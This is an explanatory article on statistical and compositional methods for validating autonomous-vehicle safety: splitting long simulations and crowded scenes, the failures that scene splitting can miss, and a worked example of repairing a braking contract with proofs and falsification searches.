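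The tool adds the failure bounds of the parts, so a 1% bound for the brakes and a 4% bound for perception give a 5% bound for the car. Vin and colleagues assume the pieces of evidence are independent when they combine the confidence levels. They leave differences between the simulator and reality to future work.

The braking proofs were written by hand, which took a long time, while Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. The proof assistant Lean checks each proof against a statement that the tool generates from the contracts, so a mistake by the AI can't produce a false theorem. If proofs become this quick to write, choosing the right assumptions will be the harder task.

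### Splitting long journeys

Long simulations take a lot of computation, and many journeys share the same stretches of road. *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues) presents a method that divides a long simulation into short ones and joins the results. The method handles only requirements that don't depend on earlier events, such as avoiding a collision. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor from the same research group that also handles requirements that depend on earlier events, such as "slow almost to a stop at most once".

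The 2026 method simulates a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve separately. To estimate a journey along a straight road and through an intersection, it uses importance sampling and gives each intersection run a weight:

weight = density of its starting state among the ends of straight-road runs ÷ density of that state among the intersection starts.

The two sets of states have to overlap. If cars often leave the straight road at 25 m/s but no intersection run starts near that speed, weighting the runs cannot make up for the missing data.

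Pomalapally and colleagues compared the method with full simulations for 28 combinations of journey and requirement. The estimates differed by 3.9 percentage points on average and by 11.6 at most. The method is therefore accurate enough for early development, but far too inaccurate to estimate the probability of a failure that occurs once in a million journeys. With equal computing time, it was no more accurate than full simulation. Its advantages are that engineers can do the short runs in parallel and reuse them for other journeys.

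The joins can also hide interactions, because the method assumes that the controller responds only to the current state. A driving program with memory may behave differently at an intersection because of something that happened on the road before it, and simulating the road and the intersection separately would miss this.

### Splitting a crowd into pairs

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, split a scene by vehicle. Their automated car turns left across a road with four other cars. Each car has 900 possible states, so a pair has 810,000 and all five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. The method calculates the probability of a collision, vᵢ, for the automated car with each other car in turn. It then combines the results:

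v(s) ≈ w₀(s) · v_base(s) + Σ wᵢ(s) · vᵢ(s).

A neural network learns the weights w and the extra estimate v_base from simulations of the whole scene. The search favours disturbances that lead to states with a high v. It caused a collision in 22% of runs, compared with 0.11% for ordinary random simulation and 3.3% when it chose all disturbances equally often.

The example collision in the paper needs only two cars. One driver signals a turn but goes straight on, and the automated car pulls out. A failure that needs three cars can disappear when the scene is split, as these constructed cases show:

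| What happens in the full scene | Automated car and A only | Automated car and B only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| B runs a red light and hits the automated car | Safe | Collision | Collision |
| The automated car swerves away from A and hits B | Safe | Safe | Collision |
| A brakes, and B swerves around it into the automated car | Safe | Safe | Collision |

In the second case, the automated car has no reason to swerve when A is missing, and in the third, B has no reason to. Both pairwise probabilities are zero, so their weighted sum cannot flag the failure, whatever the weights. Only v_base can represent it, and it can learn to do so only if the failure happens to occur in the training simulations. Pairs are therefore enough only when no vehicle, including the one under test, changes its behaviour towards a second vehicle because of a third.

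The method also disturbs only one car at each time step, which reduces the options from 2,401 to 28. If the cars act independently, about one in eight 7-second runs under the paper's disturbance model would include a step in which two or more cars are disturbed. The search can still disturb two cars 0.18 seconds apart, so this restriction probably matters less than the split into pairs.

It is safer to group vehicles that can react to one another within the run, and to split the scene only between groups. Some of the computing time should still go to the whole scene.

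### Repairing one contract

In a constructed example, a car travels at up to 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle and must stop at least 5 metres short of it. Its braking unit brakes fully once the reported distance falls to 50 metres. The contract assumes that:

- the reported distance is never more than 3 metres too long
- the brakes respond within 0.1 seconds and slow the car by at least 5 m/s².

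At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 metres before the brakes respond and 40 metres while stopping. The smallest final gap is therefore

50 − 3 − 2 − 40 = 5 metres,

and the proof succeeds.

In the first search, the engineers use a simulator of the sensors to look for a reading more than 3 metres too long. The search varies the rain, the light, and the width and angle of the vehicle ahead. In heavy rain, it finds a reading 7 metres too long. A replay with the whole car ends with a gap of 1 metre, which violates the requirement without causing a crash.

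After measuring the sensors in rain, the engineers allow for errors of up to 8 metres. With only that assumption changed, the proof fails, because the gap could shrink to 50 − 8 − 2 − 40 = 0 metres. They therefore add a run-time monitor that slows the car to 18 m/s when a rain sensor detects rain. At that speed, the car needs 34.2 metres to respond and stop, so the gap is at least 7.8 metres and the new proof succeeds. This proof assumes that errors above 3 metres occur only when the sensor detects rain, and that the car has slowed down before it needs to brake.

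The second search targets these new assumptions and finds that spray from a wet road can make the reading 6 metres too long after the rain has stopped. The rain sensor reports dry weather, so the car is still travelling at 20 m/s and could stop with a gap of only 2 metres. The engineers remove the monitor and make the car brake at 55 metres in all weather. With errors of up to 8 metres, the gap is at least 5 metres again.

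The third search uses an optimiser and 1,500 new random runs, and finds no error above 8 metres. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.2% of the sampled conditions break the assumption.

The engineers should also search the whole car for violations of the original requirement, and record whether the assumptions held in each run:

| Assumptions | Requirement | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Violated | Repair the contract or the component |
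| Broken | Met | Check whether a weaker assumption would be enough |
| Held | Violated | Look for a mistake in the proof, its model of the car or the code |

The result in the last row is the most informative, because it can occur only if the proof is wrong or the model is inaccurate. A search of the sensors alone could never produce this result.

After the third search, the engineers have a proof that covers every run in which the assumptions hold, and an estimate of how often one of those assumptions fails in the simulator. If separate tests show that the brakes fall short in at most 1% of cases, the combined bound on failures is 1.2%. If each figure has 95% confidence and the tests are independent, the combined bound has about 90% confidence.

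Repeating the process can't prove the assumption about the sensors. It may not produce a working design either, because the controller has to do more under each weaker assumption. If the car would have to brake for every distant parked vehicle, the engineers need better sensors. The proof and the searches also cover only stationary obstacles, so they don't test what happens when a vehicle pulls out.
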